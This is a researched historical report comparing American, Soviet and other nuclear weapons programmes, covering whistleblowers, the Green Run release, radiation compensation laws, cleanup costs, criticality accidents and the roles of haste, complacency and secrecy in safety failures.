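Inez Austin, who worked on Hanford's waste tanks, alleged in 1990 that Westinghouse officials had tried to take away her clearance after she raised safety concerns. The company's president said the allegation had no merit. *Hanford whistleblower settles* (Sivula, 1990) reports that she accepted a settlement that included a new job, a new performance evaluation and a month's paid leave. Bricker's compulsory psychological examinations carried a similar threat, since officials can review an employee's clearance if they doubt the employee's mental health.

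An employer can sideline someone while leaving their security clearance intact. Walter Tamosaitis, a manager on a waste treatment plant under construction at Hanford, lost his place on the project in July 2010, by his account shortly after he raised concerns about its safety. His lawyer said the contractor kept him on for 15 months without meaningful work and laid him off in 2013. He agreed to settle his case for $4.1 million (ExchangeMonitor, *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement*, 2015).

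### Medvedev and the Urals explosion

The Soviet public record contains almost nothing from people inside Mayak who objected in the 1950s. In November 1976 the biochemist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the plant's 1957 explosion in the British magazine *New Scientist*, in an article about dissent among Soviet scientists. He had never worked at Mayak and knew of the explosion only from other scientists. Soviet authorities had confined him in a psychiatric hospital in 1970 because of his political writing, and had taken away his citizenship in 1973 while he was working in London.

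Sir John Hill, who chaired Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed Medvedev's account of the Mayak accident as rubbish. Western engineers had some reason to doubt it, because their plants had never used the separation process that made Mayak's waste explosive, and Medvedev did not know the cause in detail. But they had no evidence that the accident had not happened, and a waste explosion was an awkward subject for an industry trying to reassure the public about its own waste. Lev Tumerman, a Soviet biophysicist who had emigrated to Israel, soon confirmed the core of the account. He had driven through the emptied area in 1960.

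Medvedev then searched Soviet ecology journals. Scientists had published many studies of plants, fish and animals exposed to strontium 90 and caesium 137. Soviet censors had removed references to the accident, so the papers usually didn't explain where the contamination came from. But the lakes were too large and the animals too numerous for a deliberate experiment, and the species suggested the Urals. Ecologists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee studied the same literature and concluded in 1979 that a major accident had occurred. They also noticed that the names of about thirty small communities had disappeared from Soviet maps.

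The CIA had known of the Soviet accident since 1959. Critics accuse it of keeping quiet to protect the young American nuclear industry. That may be true, but intelligence agencies rarely publish what informants tell them. The silence may have made Hanford less safe, because the accident would have been a reason to examine Hanford's own potentially explosive tanks sooner. In the Soviet Union, Medvedev's disclosure had no visible effect for more than a decade.

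### Nikitin and Kutepova

After the Soviet collapse, Russia's treatment of insiders who objected depended heavily on whether their cases reached an independent court. Alexander Nikitin, a retired naval officer and former nuclear safety inspector, helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write a report on the Northern Fleet's ageing nuclear submarines and radioactive waste. The security service arrested him in February 1996, held him for ten months and accused him of treason. Nikitin said he had used only open sources. Prosecutors relied partly on secret decrees, which a defendant could not have read before deciding what to publish. A St Petersburg court acquitted him in December 1999, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 2000.

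Nadezhda Kutepova grew up in Ozyorsk, the closed city beside Mayak, and founded a group there called Planet of Hopes, which helped people exposed to radiation by the plant argue their cases in court. In 2015 the government listed the group as a "foreign agent", and state television accused her of using foreign money for industrial espionage. She had not been convicted of anything, but the pressure forced her to end her work in the city and flee to France with her children that July. She later received asylum.

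### What made objections effective

At Hanford, who received the evidence mattered more than what it showed. DOE left Ruud's audits unread, while the newspaper printed the same findings. The recipient also had to be somewhat independent of the organisation running production. Holifield had considerable power over the AEC but used it to defend the agency, whereas Muskie's subcommittee had no nuclear programme to protect.

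Technical standing helped objectors get a hearing. Gofman's position inside an AEC laboratory made his claims more credible to the public, and Ruud could point to formal audits. Bricker had neither advantage, and even some friends found him boastful and difficult. But Gofman's credentials probably also won his cancer estimate more attention than the evidence justified. He damaged his case by calling his critics liars and idiots.

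The law protects whistle-blowers' pay better than it did in the 1980s. In 2014 the Department of Labor ordered a Hanford contractor to rehire a whistle-blower and pay $185,949 in lost wages, plus damages. But such orders usually come long after the person has left the job, so colleagues deciding whether to speak up see the punishment first. Gofman's professorship protected him better than a later payment would have, because he had it before he objected.

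These cases are not a fair sample of objectors. Reporters and historians remember people whom events later vindicated, at least in part, and nobody counted the warnings that proved groundless. One that did not hold up came from the physicist Ernest Sternglass, who claimed in 1969 that fallout had killed about 400,000 American infants. Tamplin calculated that the number was at most about 4,000. Other employees may have been right but never found anyone to listen, and they left little trace. The record therefore cannot show how often an insider's warning is correct. It is better evidence of how managers behaved before they knew whether a warning was correct. Rockwell, for example, set out to remove Bricker before it had checked his claims. Protecting only people who turn out to be right, whether in a weapons plant or an AI project, would do little for an employee who is still unsure.

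## How long compensation and cleanup took

Most of Hanford's whistle-blowers settled their cases within a few years, but people whom the weapons programmes had exposed to radiation usually waited more than four decades for compensation.

| Group | First exposure | Official disclosure or admission | First payment, benefit or award | Years from exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People along the Techa and near the 1957 explosion | 1949 | 1989 | Benefits under a 1993 law | 44 |
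| Hanford neighbours | 1944 | 1986 | Jury awards in 2005 | 61 |
| US weapons workers | about 1943 | 2000 | 2001 | about 58 |
| Uranium miners | 1942 | 1990 | about 1992 | 50 |
| People downwind of the Nevada tests | 1951 | 1990 | about 1992 | 41 |
| People downwind of the 1945 test in New Mexico | 1945 | 2025 | Eligible from 2025 | 80 |
| Rocky Flats neighbours | 1957 | 1970 | Settlement in 2016 | 59 |

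These intervals overstate how long a sick person waited, because most cancers take years to appear. They also don't show how early some officials knew of the harm. Government doctors had linked uranium miners' lung cancers to their work by the early 1960s, but Congress did not apologise until 1990.

American miners and weapons workers received money within about two years of officials admitting the harm, because Congress passed laws to pay them. The neighbours of Hanford and Rocky Flats had to sue, and waited 19 and 46 years respectively. This comparison makes Congress look a little faster than it was, since legislators tend to admit harm when they are ready to pay for it.

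### The Green Run

On the night of 2 December 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately released a cloud of radioactive gas. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, and the Air Force wanted to estimate Soviet plutonium production by detecting the gases that separation plants give off. In March, aircrews had tracked Hanford's own gases for less than 2 miles, because by then the plant was holding most of them back. ACHRE, a presidential committee on Cold War radiation experiments, reported that the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric agreed in October to create a stronger source.

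Operators normally let irradiated fuel cool for 90 days or more before dissolving it. For this test, they waited only 16 days, and it was called the Green Run because fuel cooled so briefly was considered "green". Iodine 131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a quarter remained after 16 days, while less than a two-thousandth would have remained after 90. The operators also did not use the scrubbers that usually removed about 90 percent of the iodine.

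GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) puts the release at about 7,800 curies of iodine, almost twice the forecast. An aircraft detected the cloud more than 100 miles away, but in the poor weather much of the iodine came down nearby. Some vegetation had up to 400 times the iodine level then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Two officials who ran the test later disagreed about who had approved the weather conditions. One said the contractor's staff had, and the other said the Air Force had gone ahead against the AEC's wishes.

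Nobody warned people living nearby. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk negligible but wrote that his radiation safety staff would oppose doing it again. ACHRE also thought the health effects were quite limited. But the planners could not have judged the risk properly, because they did not yet know that children receive most of their iodine dose through milk.

Secrecy about the Green Run's purpose was reasonable, because the Soviet Union could have learned from it how to hide its plants, but that does not explain why the release itself stayed secret until 1986. Mark Goodman, who studied the government's deliberate releases, notes that officials acknowledged the intelligence purpose only in 1993. There is also little evidence that the test was useful. A 1952 AEC review of intelligence methods mentioned it only in a list of uses of a particular instrument.

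Routine production at Hanford put nearly 685,000 curies of iodine into the air between 1944 and 1947, more than eighty times as much as the Green Run. In 1946 Hanford sent a biologist posing as an Agriculture Department specialist to local farms to measure iodine in animals' thyroids without the owners' knowledge. The Arms Control Association's *The Destructive Legacy of Plutonium Reprocessing*, by a longtime Hanford campaigner, says managers knew about contaminated milk in the first year of operation. ACHRE says they learned of it after the Green Run. The farm visits show that managers at least suspected iodine was reaching livestock.

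### The 1986 documents and the health studies

On 27 February 1986 DOE released 19,000 pages of Hanford's monitoring reports. Thousands more followed, and The Spokesman-Review's lawyers fought in court for some of the most sensitive, according to the newspaper's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*. The reports showed that most of the contamination came from normal operations.

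Residents wanted to know what doses they had received, but Hanford had taken too few samples to determine them. Researchers built computer models of how much iodine had left the stacks, where the wind had carried it, and how much local milk and food people had consumed. DOE gave this work in 1987 to a laboratory run by Battelle, a longtime Hanford contractor. Critics saw a conflict of interest, so DOE created a panel to guide the project and in 1992 transferred the funding to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The project found that up to two million people might have received harmful doses.

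A separate study, also funded by the CDC, examined more than 3,000 people who had been young children when the releases were highest. Its final report in 2002 found no more thyroid cancer than expected. Critics replied that the analysis had not properly accounted for uncertainty in the doses, a serious objection because errors in individual doses can obscure a real link between dose and disease. ATSDR, the federal agency that assesses health risks from toxic sites, could not reach a definitive conclusion about past exposures either.

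ACHRE had predicted that many residents would not believe a reassuring result, however good the study was. One farmer had told the committee that every family along a "death mile" had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer. If the study was right, secrecy had also deprived people like him of reassurance they could trust.

### Fifteen years to reach a jury

The first dose estimates came out in 1990, and Hanford's neighbours began suing its contractors that year. There were more than 2,000 plaintiffs, according to the federal appeals court's 2008 ruling in *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (Ninth Circuit). The trial judge dismissed the claims of people who could not show that Hanford's radiation had doubled their risk of illness, but the appeals court reversed this in 2002.

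The two sides then chose twelve test cases. The judge dismissed six before trial, and a jury heard the other six in April 2005. Two people with thyroid cancer won $227,508 and $317,251. Three others lost, and the sixth lost at a second trial after the first jury could not agree on a verdict.

The main difficulty was proving what caused the illnesses. Published studies had firmly linked thyroid disease only to doses of at least 100 rads (about 1 sievert to the thyroid), and none of the six had received that much. Washington State law also required them to prove that they would not have become ill but for Hanford.

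The contractors did not dispute the releases but argued, according to Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*, that the federal government had been in charge of safety. The appeals court held them liable even for emissions within federal limits. It upheld the two awards and overturned the verdicts against three of the other plaintiffs. By about 2006, the litigation had cost the federal government more than $70 million, over a hundred times the two awards combined. Settlements ended the last claims in 2015.

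Neighbours of Rocky Flats sued in 1990 over plutonium from the plant, seeking compensation for lost property value rather than illness. They won a jury verdict in 2006, but an appeals court overturned it in 2010. Dow and Rockwell settled for $375 million in 2016, and the federal government covered the cost.

### Laws that presume the cause

Suing the government itself was even harder. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah held it liable in 10 of 24 test cases brought by people downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because the law protects the government from suits over its policy decisions.

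Congress responded with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which presumes that radiation caused a claimant's illness if the claimant meets set requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) lists the current requirements. A miner must have worked for at least a year in a uranium mine in one of eleven states between 1942 and 1990 and have a listed disease, such as lung cancer. A person downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests generally must have spent a year in a listed area during the testing period and have a listed cancer. Neither has to prove how much radiation they received. These rules inevitably compensate some people whose cancer had another cause, but they avoid disputes like the one at Hanford.

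The act expired in June 2024, and the Justice Department stopped accepting claims. Congress renewed it in July 2025 and raised the payment for people downwind from $50,000 to $100,000. The renewed act covers people downwind throughout Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, including those exposed to the 1945 test. It also covers people who lived near certain nuclear sites or their waste in Alaska, Kentucky, Missouri and Tennessee. Miners still receive $100,000, the amount set in 1990, although prices have more than doubled since then.

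The law still does not cover people who lived near Hanford and Rocky Flats. Wind carried radioactive iodine from Hanford into northern Idaho, where someone with thyroid cancer can now claim compensation for fallout from Nevada, but someone across the border in Washington, closer to Hanford, cannot.

By 17 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) had awarded more than $1 billion under the renewed act, on over 14,000 of some 67,000 claims. The Justice Department's *Awards to Date* (2026) lists another $2.74 billion for claims filed before the renewal, for a total of more than $3.7 billion. In late August the approval rate under the renewed act was 99.5 percent, up from about 75 percent before. But officials had decided fewer than a fifth of the new claims by then, and may have started with the easiest.

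The act will expire again at the end of 2027. In August 2026, Guam's delegate to Congress introduced a bill that would renew and expand it (Obee, 2026, *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here*).

### How the workers' programme decides a claim

Congress created a compensation programme for nuclear weapons workers in 2000. It began on 31 July 2001 and paid $293 million in its first year, according to EHS Today's *$293 Million in Compensation Paid Out to Nuclear Weapon Workers*. A worker whose cancer qualifies receives $150,000 and medical care. In 2004 Congress added payments for contractors' employees made ill by toxic substances (Insurance Journal, 2010).

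For most cancers, government scientists first estimate the worker's dose from records such as badge readings. The Labor Department then calculates the probability that radiation caused the cancer:

*probability of causation = extra risk from radiation ÷ total risk*

In an invented example, a machinist develops colon cancer after being exposed to radiation at work. Among 1,000 people like him, 40 would develop the disease without that exposure. The best estimate is that a dose like his would raise that number to 52. Radiation would then account for 12 of the 52 cases, or 23 percent, so it probably did not cause his cancer.

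The programme uses the upper 99 percent limit instead of the best estimate. Scientists are 99 percent confident that the true probability is no higher than this limit. If the upper estimate is 84 cases instead of 52, radiation accounts for 44 of the 84, or 52 percent. The machinist then qualifies, because the rule requires at least 50 percent. If the upper estimate were 76 cases, the result would be 47 percent, and he would receive nothing for the cancer under this rule.

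The 50 percent threshold amounts to a doubling of risk, the same test the trial judge applied to Hanford's neighbours. Workers have a much better chance of meeting it because the rule resolves scientific uncertainty in their favour.

When records are too poor to reconstruct doses accurately, officials can place a whole group of workers in a "special exposure cohort". Members who worked long enough and develop a listed cancer qualify for compensation automatically, without a dose estimate, so missing records help the worker instead of the employer. In 2026 the Labor Department announced a cohort for people who worked at Savannah River from 1991 to 1993.

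By 7 August 2026 the programme had paid $32.98 billion, about half of it for medical bills, according to *Department of Labor’s Presentation to the National Institute for Occupational Safety* (Hanauer, 2026). Twenty-five years after it began, the programme was still receiving about 261 new claims a week.

### The Russian law of 1993

A Russian law of May 1993 gave people exposed to the Techa discharges and the 1957 explosion the kinds of benefits Chernobyl's victims already received. It also covered clean-up workers. A 1998 law replaced it and tied many residents' benefits to their estimated lifetime dose, with thresholds at 0.07 and 0.35 sieverts.

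These thresholds are stricter than they may look, because individual dose estimates for the Techa are rough and the Russian law has no equivalent of the American allowance for uncertainty. Residents therefore bear the consequences of Mayak's failure to monitor the river in its early years.

### Cleaning up

Hanford's cleanup has become far more expensive than planned. The first estimate was $50 billion, with completion in 2018. By about 2006 DOE had spent more than $31 billion and expected to finish in 2035 at the earliest. In 2025 it estimated the remaining cost at $364 billion to $589 billion. Much of the work involves 177 underground tanks, which hold roughly 50 million gallons of highly radioactive waste.

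Rocky Flats was smaller and had no comparable tanks. Contractors finished the main cleanup there in 2005 for about $7 billion, eleven years before the neighbours' settlement.

### Who paid for the harm

Du Pont at first refused to run Hanford, then agreed for patriotic reasons and took a fee of one dollar. General Electric also agreed to make no profit when it took over in 1946. A company would have had little reason to risk ruinous lawsuits on those terms. The government protected its contractors through indemnity, a promise to pay their liabilities. Congress put nuclear indemnity into law in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, partly to attract private companies to the industry and partly to ensure that victims could be compensated.

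Indemnity left contractors with little to lose financially if their plants harmed the neighbours. But the pressure for production sometimes came from the AEC. General Electric asked for longer cooling times to reduce Hanford's iodine releases, and the AEC refused. Making General Electric pay for the harm would not have changed that decision unless the company had been willing to stop work.

The AEC did not bear the cost either. Secrecy kept neighbours from suing for four decades. By then, other officials were in charge and the AEC no longer existed. Payments under the 1990 act come from general tax revenue, so they do not reduce the weapons budget. Still, an agency might limit harm for reasons other than liability. After an outside panel told the AEC that wartime risks were no longer justified, Hanford continued to reduce its emissions, and by 1949 its daily iodine releases were a thousandth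 of their wartime peak.

The argument that contractors would not have worked without indemnity is strong for the wartime plants, but it does not show that the protection had to be so complete. The government also paid the Hanford contractors' legal costs, so they could fight claims for years. The contractors also sought immunity, arguing that they had followed government orders. Addicott (1997), in *Double Indemnity for Operators of Nuclear Facilities?*, objected that indemnity already protected them and that immunity would deny money to people with legitimate claims. The appeals court also rejected immunity. In 1988 Congress kept the indemnity but allowed DOE to fine many contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, and large companies continued to take the work.

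## Soviet and Western records compared, and whether haste or complacency was to blame

The Soviet record looks somewhat worse when measured by the number of criticality accidents, or unintended chain reactions, and much worse when measured by radiation doses. Workers at the American weapons plants and people living near them waited at least as long for compensation as people around Mayak, but most of them had received much smaller doses.

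### Criticality accidents in four countries

The best common dataset is *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), written jointly by specialists from Los Alamos and from the Russian institute that oversees criticality safety at the main Russian plants. It describes 22 accidents in plants that processed plutonium or enriched uranium.

| | Soviet Union and Russia | United States | Britain | Japan |
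|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1958 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1958 to 1965 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1965 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All accidents | 13 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

*Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a paper from the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee, reports that the nine people who died had been within about a metre of the chain reaction. Only the Japanese accident gave members of the public measurable doses. The dataset is therefore evidence of how carefully plants handled their material rather than of harm to people living nearby.

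Russia had 13 accidents and the United States had 7, which is only weak evidence that Russia was less careful. If both countries had handled the same amount of material with equal care, chance alone would split 20 accidents at least this unevenly about one time in four. A fair comparison would divide each country's accidents by the amount of material it processed. Gephart (2010), in *A short history of waste management at the Hanford Site*, puts American plutonium production at 104 tonnes, 67 of them from Hanford. Russia has not published its own total. Even with it, the comparison would be incomplete, because 13 of the 20 accidents involved enriched uranium.

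The counts also depend on reporting. The joint review says it includes every Russian criticality accident, but a year earlier Vargo (1999) had warned in *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia* that his list might be incomplete. He noted that the United States had reported 21 accidents in research experiments by 1966, while he knew of only one in Russia. The joint review then added five more.

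The earliest accident in the review nearly went unrecorded. In March 1953 two Mayak operators pumped plutonium solution into a vessel that was listed in the log as empty but already held five litres. The liquid foamed and grew hot. Neither man had any training in criticality and the building had no alarm, so they finished their shift and told nobody. Managers found out only because one of the operators fell ill two days later, so a smaller burst of radiation would probably have left no trace in the records. The sick operator had received about twice the dose that kills half of those exposed. He lost both legs and lived another 35 years.

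The timing of the accidents is more informative than the totals. Both countries had most of their accidents between 1958 and 1965, when production was growing fast and few plants had criticality specialists. The rate then fell about tenfold in both. Before the first accident, nearly all Soviet process vessels had unsafe shapes, because wide vessels hold more and so increase production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. The two countries thus made and corrected similar mistakes at about the same time despite their rival political systems, although the Soviet accidents were somewhat more severe, and all three survivors who lost limbs were Soviet workers.

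### Doses to workers

Mayak's workers averaged about 0.2 sieverts or more a year until 1953, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*. The average American now takes more than 30 years to receive that much. Many Mayak workers also inhaled plutonium, and they had no respirators until about 1958.

A study of 22,377 Mayak workers, *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, gives an average career dose of about 0.43 sieverts. Workers at Hanford, three other American weapons sites and a naval shipyard averaged about 0.02 sieverts, roughly a twentieth as much.

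The combined radiation dose to workers was also probably higher at Mayak, a single Soviet plant, than in the entire American weapons complex during its first two decades. The Mayak workers' doses add up to about 9,600 sieverts. *Doses to workers in the United States nuclear weapons program* estimates 1,720 sieverts for the whole American programme between 1940 and 1960, when it employed several hundred thousand people. The periods differ, so the ratio is only rough.

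*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes Mayak's high doses to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. That can only be part of the explanation, because Soviet officials had adopted sanitary standards in 1948. Doses also fell after 1953 while the plant kept producing plutonium, and in recent decades the average dose has been no more than 0.005 sieverts a year. Much of the early exposure was therefore avoidable.

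### The Techa and the Columbia

Degteva, Shagina and colleagues (2012), in *Reevaluation of Waterborne Releases of Radioactive Materials from the Mayak Production Association*, estimate that Mayak released about 3.1 million curies (114 million billion becquerels) into the Techa. About half came from accidents in late 1951, so Mayak's decision to start production without proper waste storage explains only part of the total.

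Hanford's main discharge to the Columbia was reactor cooling water. Its first eight reactors drew this water from the river and returned it after a short time in storage basins. Neutrons in the reactors made some of the substances dissolved in the water radioactive. More dangerous fission products escaped into the water when fuel cladding burst, which happened nearly 2,000 times over the life of the reactors. Hanford kept its most radioactive separation waste in tanks, while Mayak at first put such waste in the Techa River.

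| | Techa | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | Residents of villages that the authorities evacuated | The most exposed adults downstream |
| Estimated dose | Village averages from 0.035 to 1.7 sieverts | Up to 0.015 sieverts between 1944 and 1992 |

The Techa figures come from Standring and colleagues, and the Columbia figures from *Radiation doses from Hanford Site releases to the atmosphere and the Columbia*. Even in the least exposed of the evacuated villages, the average dose was more than twice the highest estimate for an adult on the Columbia. That estimate may be too low for Native Americans, because the original study probably underestimated how much fish they ate, according to a check commissioned by a federal health agency, Risk Assessment Corporation's *A Risk-Based Screening Analysis for Radionuclides Released to the Columbia River*.

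Geography accounts for some of the difference. The Columbia carries as much water in under six hours as all the liquid waste Mayak put into the Techa. But the site was a deliberate choice. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the plutonium plants far from the populated east, partly because an accident there might cause a "Congressional investigation to end all Congressional investigations." Unlike Mayak's managers, he had to consider a legislature that could hold him to account, even in wartime secrecy.

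Hanford's worst releases went into the air, so comparing only the rivers makes it look better than it was. The most exposed child nearby probably received a thyroid dose of about 2.3 sieverts, mainly from iodine in milk. The highest thyroid dose measured in a child after the Windscale fire was 0.16 sieverts.

The Soviet record was therefore much worse for workers and for people living along the river, but not clearly worse in the number of criticality accidents. Race pressure alone cannot explain the gap, because the Americans also hurried. They skipped the usual pilot plants and sometimes processed fuel earlier than planned when demand for plutonium rose. Besides hurrying, Mayak's managers left workers with little protection, and no outside body could object.

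### Tests for haste and complacency

Almost every weapons plant was under some pressure to produce, so that pressure alone is poor evidence that haste caused an accident. Better evidence would be a specific deadline that influenced a decision behind the accident, a step that staff skipped to save time, or a warning that managers overruled to keep to schedule. Signs of complacency include conditions that slowly worsened over years, anomalies that staff saw and dismissed, and checks that lapsed.

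| Accident | Signs of haste | Signs of complacency | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techa discharges, 1949 to 1951 | Production began without a store for the worst waste | None clear; monitoring had not yet begun | Haste at first |
| Mayak tank, 1957 | Equipment that nobody could repair, but no known deadline | Over a year without cooling | Complacency |
| Windscale, 1957 | Core altered to make tritium before a test ban; longer gaps between annealings | Annealing continued without a proper manual | Haste |
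| Rocky Flats, 1957 | Temporary workshop opened before its replacement was ready | Staff had blocked the heat detectors | Both |
| Rocky Flats, 1969 | No deadline | Recommendations from 1957 not carried out; small fires seen as normal | Complacency |
| Savannah River, 1988 | Restart approved within a day | Operators used to wrong predictions | Complacency |
| Baikonur, 1960 | Launch moved up to beat an anniversary; proposal to drain the missile refused | Overconfidence, according to the inquiry | Haste |
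| Thresher, 1963 | Most older joints left untested; yard commander trying to meet a deadline | Specifications treated as goals | Both |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | New procedures issued the evening before | Earlier oxygen tests had passed without a fire | Both |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Anniversaries approaching; objections overruled | None clear | Haste |

The clearest cases of haste include two launches, which had set dates, and the altered reactor at Windscale. A plant that runs all year has fewer such dates, and its staff have more time to get used to its faults. The tests may also miss some haste, especially in the Soviet Union, because a manager's fear of missing a deadline may never be written down, whereas a lapsed check shows up in a logbook.

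### Four later accidents

In late 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union had criticality accidents eight weeks apart. The American one, at a plant in Idaho that recovered uranium from used fuel, clearly involved complacency. A leaking water valve slowly diluted a chemical solution meant to keep uranium from building up in a processing column. The alarm on the solution's mixing tank was broken, and a second alarm shown on the plant's drawings had never been installed. A chart recorder that would have shown the tank's level had run out of paper, and operators were following an out-of-date procedure that did not require them to test the solution. Uranium in the column rose from less than 1 kilogram to about 10 before a chain reaction began. Thick shielding protected the staff.

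The Soviet accident happened on 13 December at Tomsk-7, a closed city in Siberia, where workers moved plutonium ingots between gloveboxes in shielded containers. The limit at this workstation was one ingot per container, but a container had room for more than a critical mass, and managers relied on the staff not to overload it. An operator who wanted to finish quickly asked a colleague to help, which the rules forbade. The colleague misunderstood and put an ingot into a container that already held one. The first operator came back, did not check what his colleague had done, and began adding two more. The fourth ingot started a chain reaction, and the first operator lost both arms up to the elbows.

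McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the Tomsk-7 operator's shortcut to "production pressures." He skipped a check to save time, which meets one test for haste, but they mention no deadline or foreign rival. Workers also take shortcuts to avoid tedious work. In January 1958, a team at Mayak finished an experiment meant to prevent criticality accidents and began draining the uranium solution into small, safe bottles. They got tired of the slow procedure and lifted the vessel to pour out the rest. The movement changed the liquid's shape, and the workers' bodies reflected neutrons back into it, setting off a chain reaction. Three of them died within a week.

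The accident at Novosibirsk, Russia, in May 1997 is the clearest case of complacency in the review. The plant etched uranium fuel rods in chemical baths, and the used liquid went into two tall, thin tanks. Regulators had approved the tanks for uranium enriched to 36 percent, but in the mid-1980s the plant switched to 90 percent without consulting them. Over the years uranium settled in the tanks, and their walls bulged, leaving the tanks about a third wider than designed in places. In 1996 staff found 5.5 kilograms of uranium-bearing deposit in another vessel in the same system, but nobody checked the tanks. The tanks held about 24 kilograms of uranium when the first chain reaction began. Five more followed over the next 26 hours, but nobody received a significant dose of radiation.

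The accident at Tokaimura, Japan, in September 1999 involved neither an arms race nor military secrecy. Three workers at JCO, a private fuel company, were preparing uranium solution for an experimental reactor. JCO's licence required them to dissolve the uranium in a special vessel and store the solution in narrow columns, but the company's own procedure replaced the vessel with steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The workers departed from that procedure too. They poured the solution into a wide tank instead of the columns, because the columns' tap was only 10 centimetres above the floor, which made it awkward to fill bottles. The tank had a stirrer and was easier to empty. As they poured in the seventh batch, a chain reaction began. It continued for about 20 hours, and two of the workers died months later.

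The workers had broken the rules, but the regulator had accepted the licence's claim that a criticality accident was not credible, and the plant had no criticality alarm system. Commercial pressure for efficiency encouraged the shortcuts, and complacency left no one prepared for the consequences. A project without a foreign rival can therefore develop many of the same problems.

### How rushed designs fail in routine years

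The date of an accident can be misleading about its cause, because decisions made in a hurry may do harm only much later. Stainless steel was scarce during the war, so Hanford's waste tanks were built with carbon steel, which acid dissolves. Operators therefore had to neutralize the acidic waste with large amounts of sodium hydroxide before storing it. The tanks had a single steel shell and an expected life of about 20 years. The plant confirmed the first leak in 1959 but kept building single-shell tanks until 1964.

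The war explains the choice of steel in 1943, but not the tanks that Hanford built after the 1959 leak. People in a hurry accept a hazard temporarily, then their successors come to see it as normal and keep the equipment because replacing it would interrupt production. The same thing happened with the wide Soviet vessels, the coolers at Mayak and the removal of the wall at Rocky Flats.

Haste and complacency therefore often contribute to the same accident, one after the other. Slowing down at the start would have prevented some of these hazards, but once a hazard was built in, only later checks could remove it. But not every bad design comes from haste, and the awkward tap at Tokaimura could have come from ordinary carelessness.

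### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have occasional disasters however well people run them. He thought the risk was greatest in systems where both the parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee and trouble spreads too fast for people to stop it. Extra safety equipment may not help, because it adds more parts that can interact.

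A criticality accident at Windscale in August 1970 fits this theory well. The plant recovered plutonium from scrap by processing it in batches of water-based solution, each too dilute to sustain a chain reaction. Each batch drained from a vessel through a trap, a deep bend in the pipe that kept contaminated liquid from flowing back.

1. Some organic solvent got into the vessel. It was lighter than the solution, so 7.6 metres of solution in one arm of the trap could hold up more than 10 metres of solvent in the other. The solvent could not drain away.
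2. Each batch that passed through left a little plutonium in the solvent. After months, perhaps as long as two years, about 39 litres of solvent held more than 2 kilograms.
3. While a batch was pouring in, the stream of dilute solution kept the vessel safe. Just after one transfer ended, the liquids stayed partly mixed for a few seconds, which was enough to start a chain reaction.

The chain reaction stopped within 10 seconds, and the two people in the plant received only small doses. Nobody had rushed or ignored an alarm, and a safety feature had helped cause the accident. Better accounting for the plutonium might have revealed the build-up, but each loss was small. The radiation shielding that fuelled the 1969 fire at Rocky Flats also supports Perrow's argument, although experts there had already reported that it would burn.

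Most of the other accidents fit his theory less well. Pouring too much uranium into a wide tank at Tokaimura was a simple mistake with a known danger. At Novosibirsk the uranium built up for over a decade, which gave staff plenty of time to find it.

High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that had very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup for people as well as equipment, leaders who put safety first, and staff who looked for and reported small errors. Naval Reactors had many of these features.

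The fall in criticality accidents after 1965 seems to support this view, because production continued while plants appointed specialists, wrote standards and trained operators. But the plants also replaced wide vessels with narrow ones, which stay safe even when someone makes a mistake. Perrow would expect this change to work too, because it makes the system more forgiving. The review credits both kinds of change but does not measure their effects separately.

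High-reliability theory is better at explaining why some organisations learn from small errors. In December 1968 a shift supervisor at Mayak found more plutonium in a tank than the rules allowed. He had an operator use an improvised method to move some of it into a portable vessel, which started a chain reaction. The operator lost both legs and a hand. The supervisor then tricked a radiation officer into leaving, went back in alone and set off a larger chain reaction, which killed him. McLaughlin and colleagues blame his excessive concern with correcting the problem before managers discovered it, and recommend rules that encourage people to report such problems instead of punishing them.

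However, the theory is based on organisations that already had good records, so it shows less about how to create such an organisation in a hurry, or how to keep it careful after years of success. Even the Navy's submarine safety programme had become complacent by the mid-1980s.

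## What secrecy did to safety, and when disaster led to reform

Staff can learn from an error only if someone tells them about it. In the weapons programmes, secrecy kept knowledge of hazards from workers, other plants, senior officials and people living nearby. Some of this secrecy protected real military secrets, and some protected agencies from embarrassment and lawsuits.

### People who did not know the danger

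In March 1953 two operators at Mayak caused a chain reaction and did not recognise it. Brown blames the ignorance of Mayak's workers on cost-cutting in training as well as secrecy.

American uranium miners were just as uninformed, although telling them would have revealed no weapon secret. In 1949 the U.S. Public Health Service began measuring radon, a radioactive gas, in the mines. To get into privately owned mines, its investigators promised the owners not to warn the miners directly, according to ACHRE, the presidential committee on radiation experiments. By January 1951 they had found radon levels 10 to 1,000 times those considered acceptable in factories, and they told the AEC that the gas would probably injure the miners. Hundreds of miners died early. Duncan Holaday, who directed the study, later testified that "you knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing."

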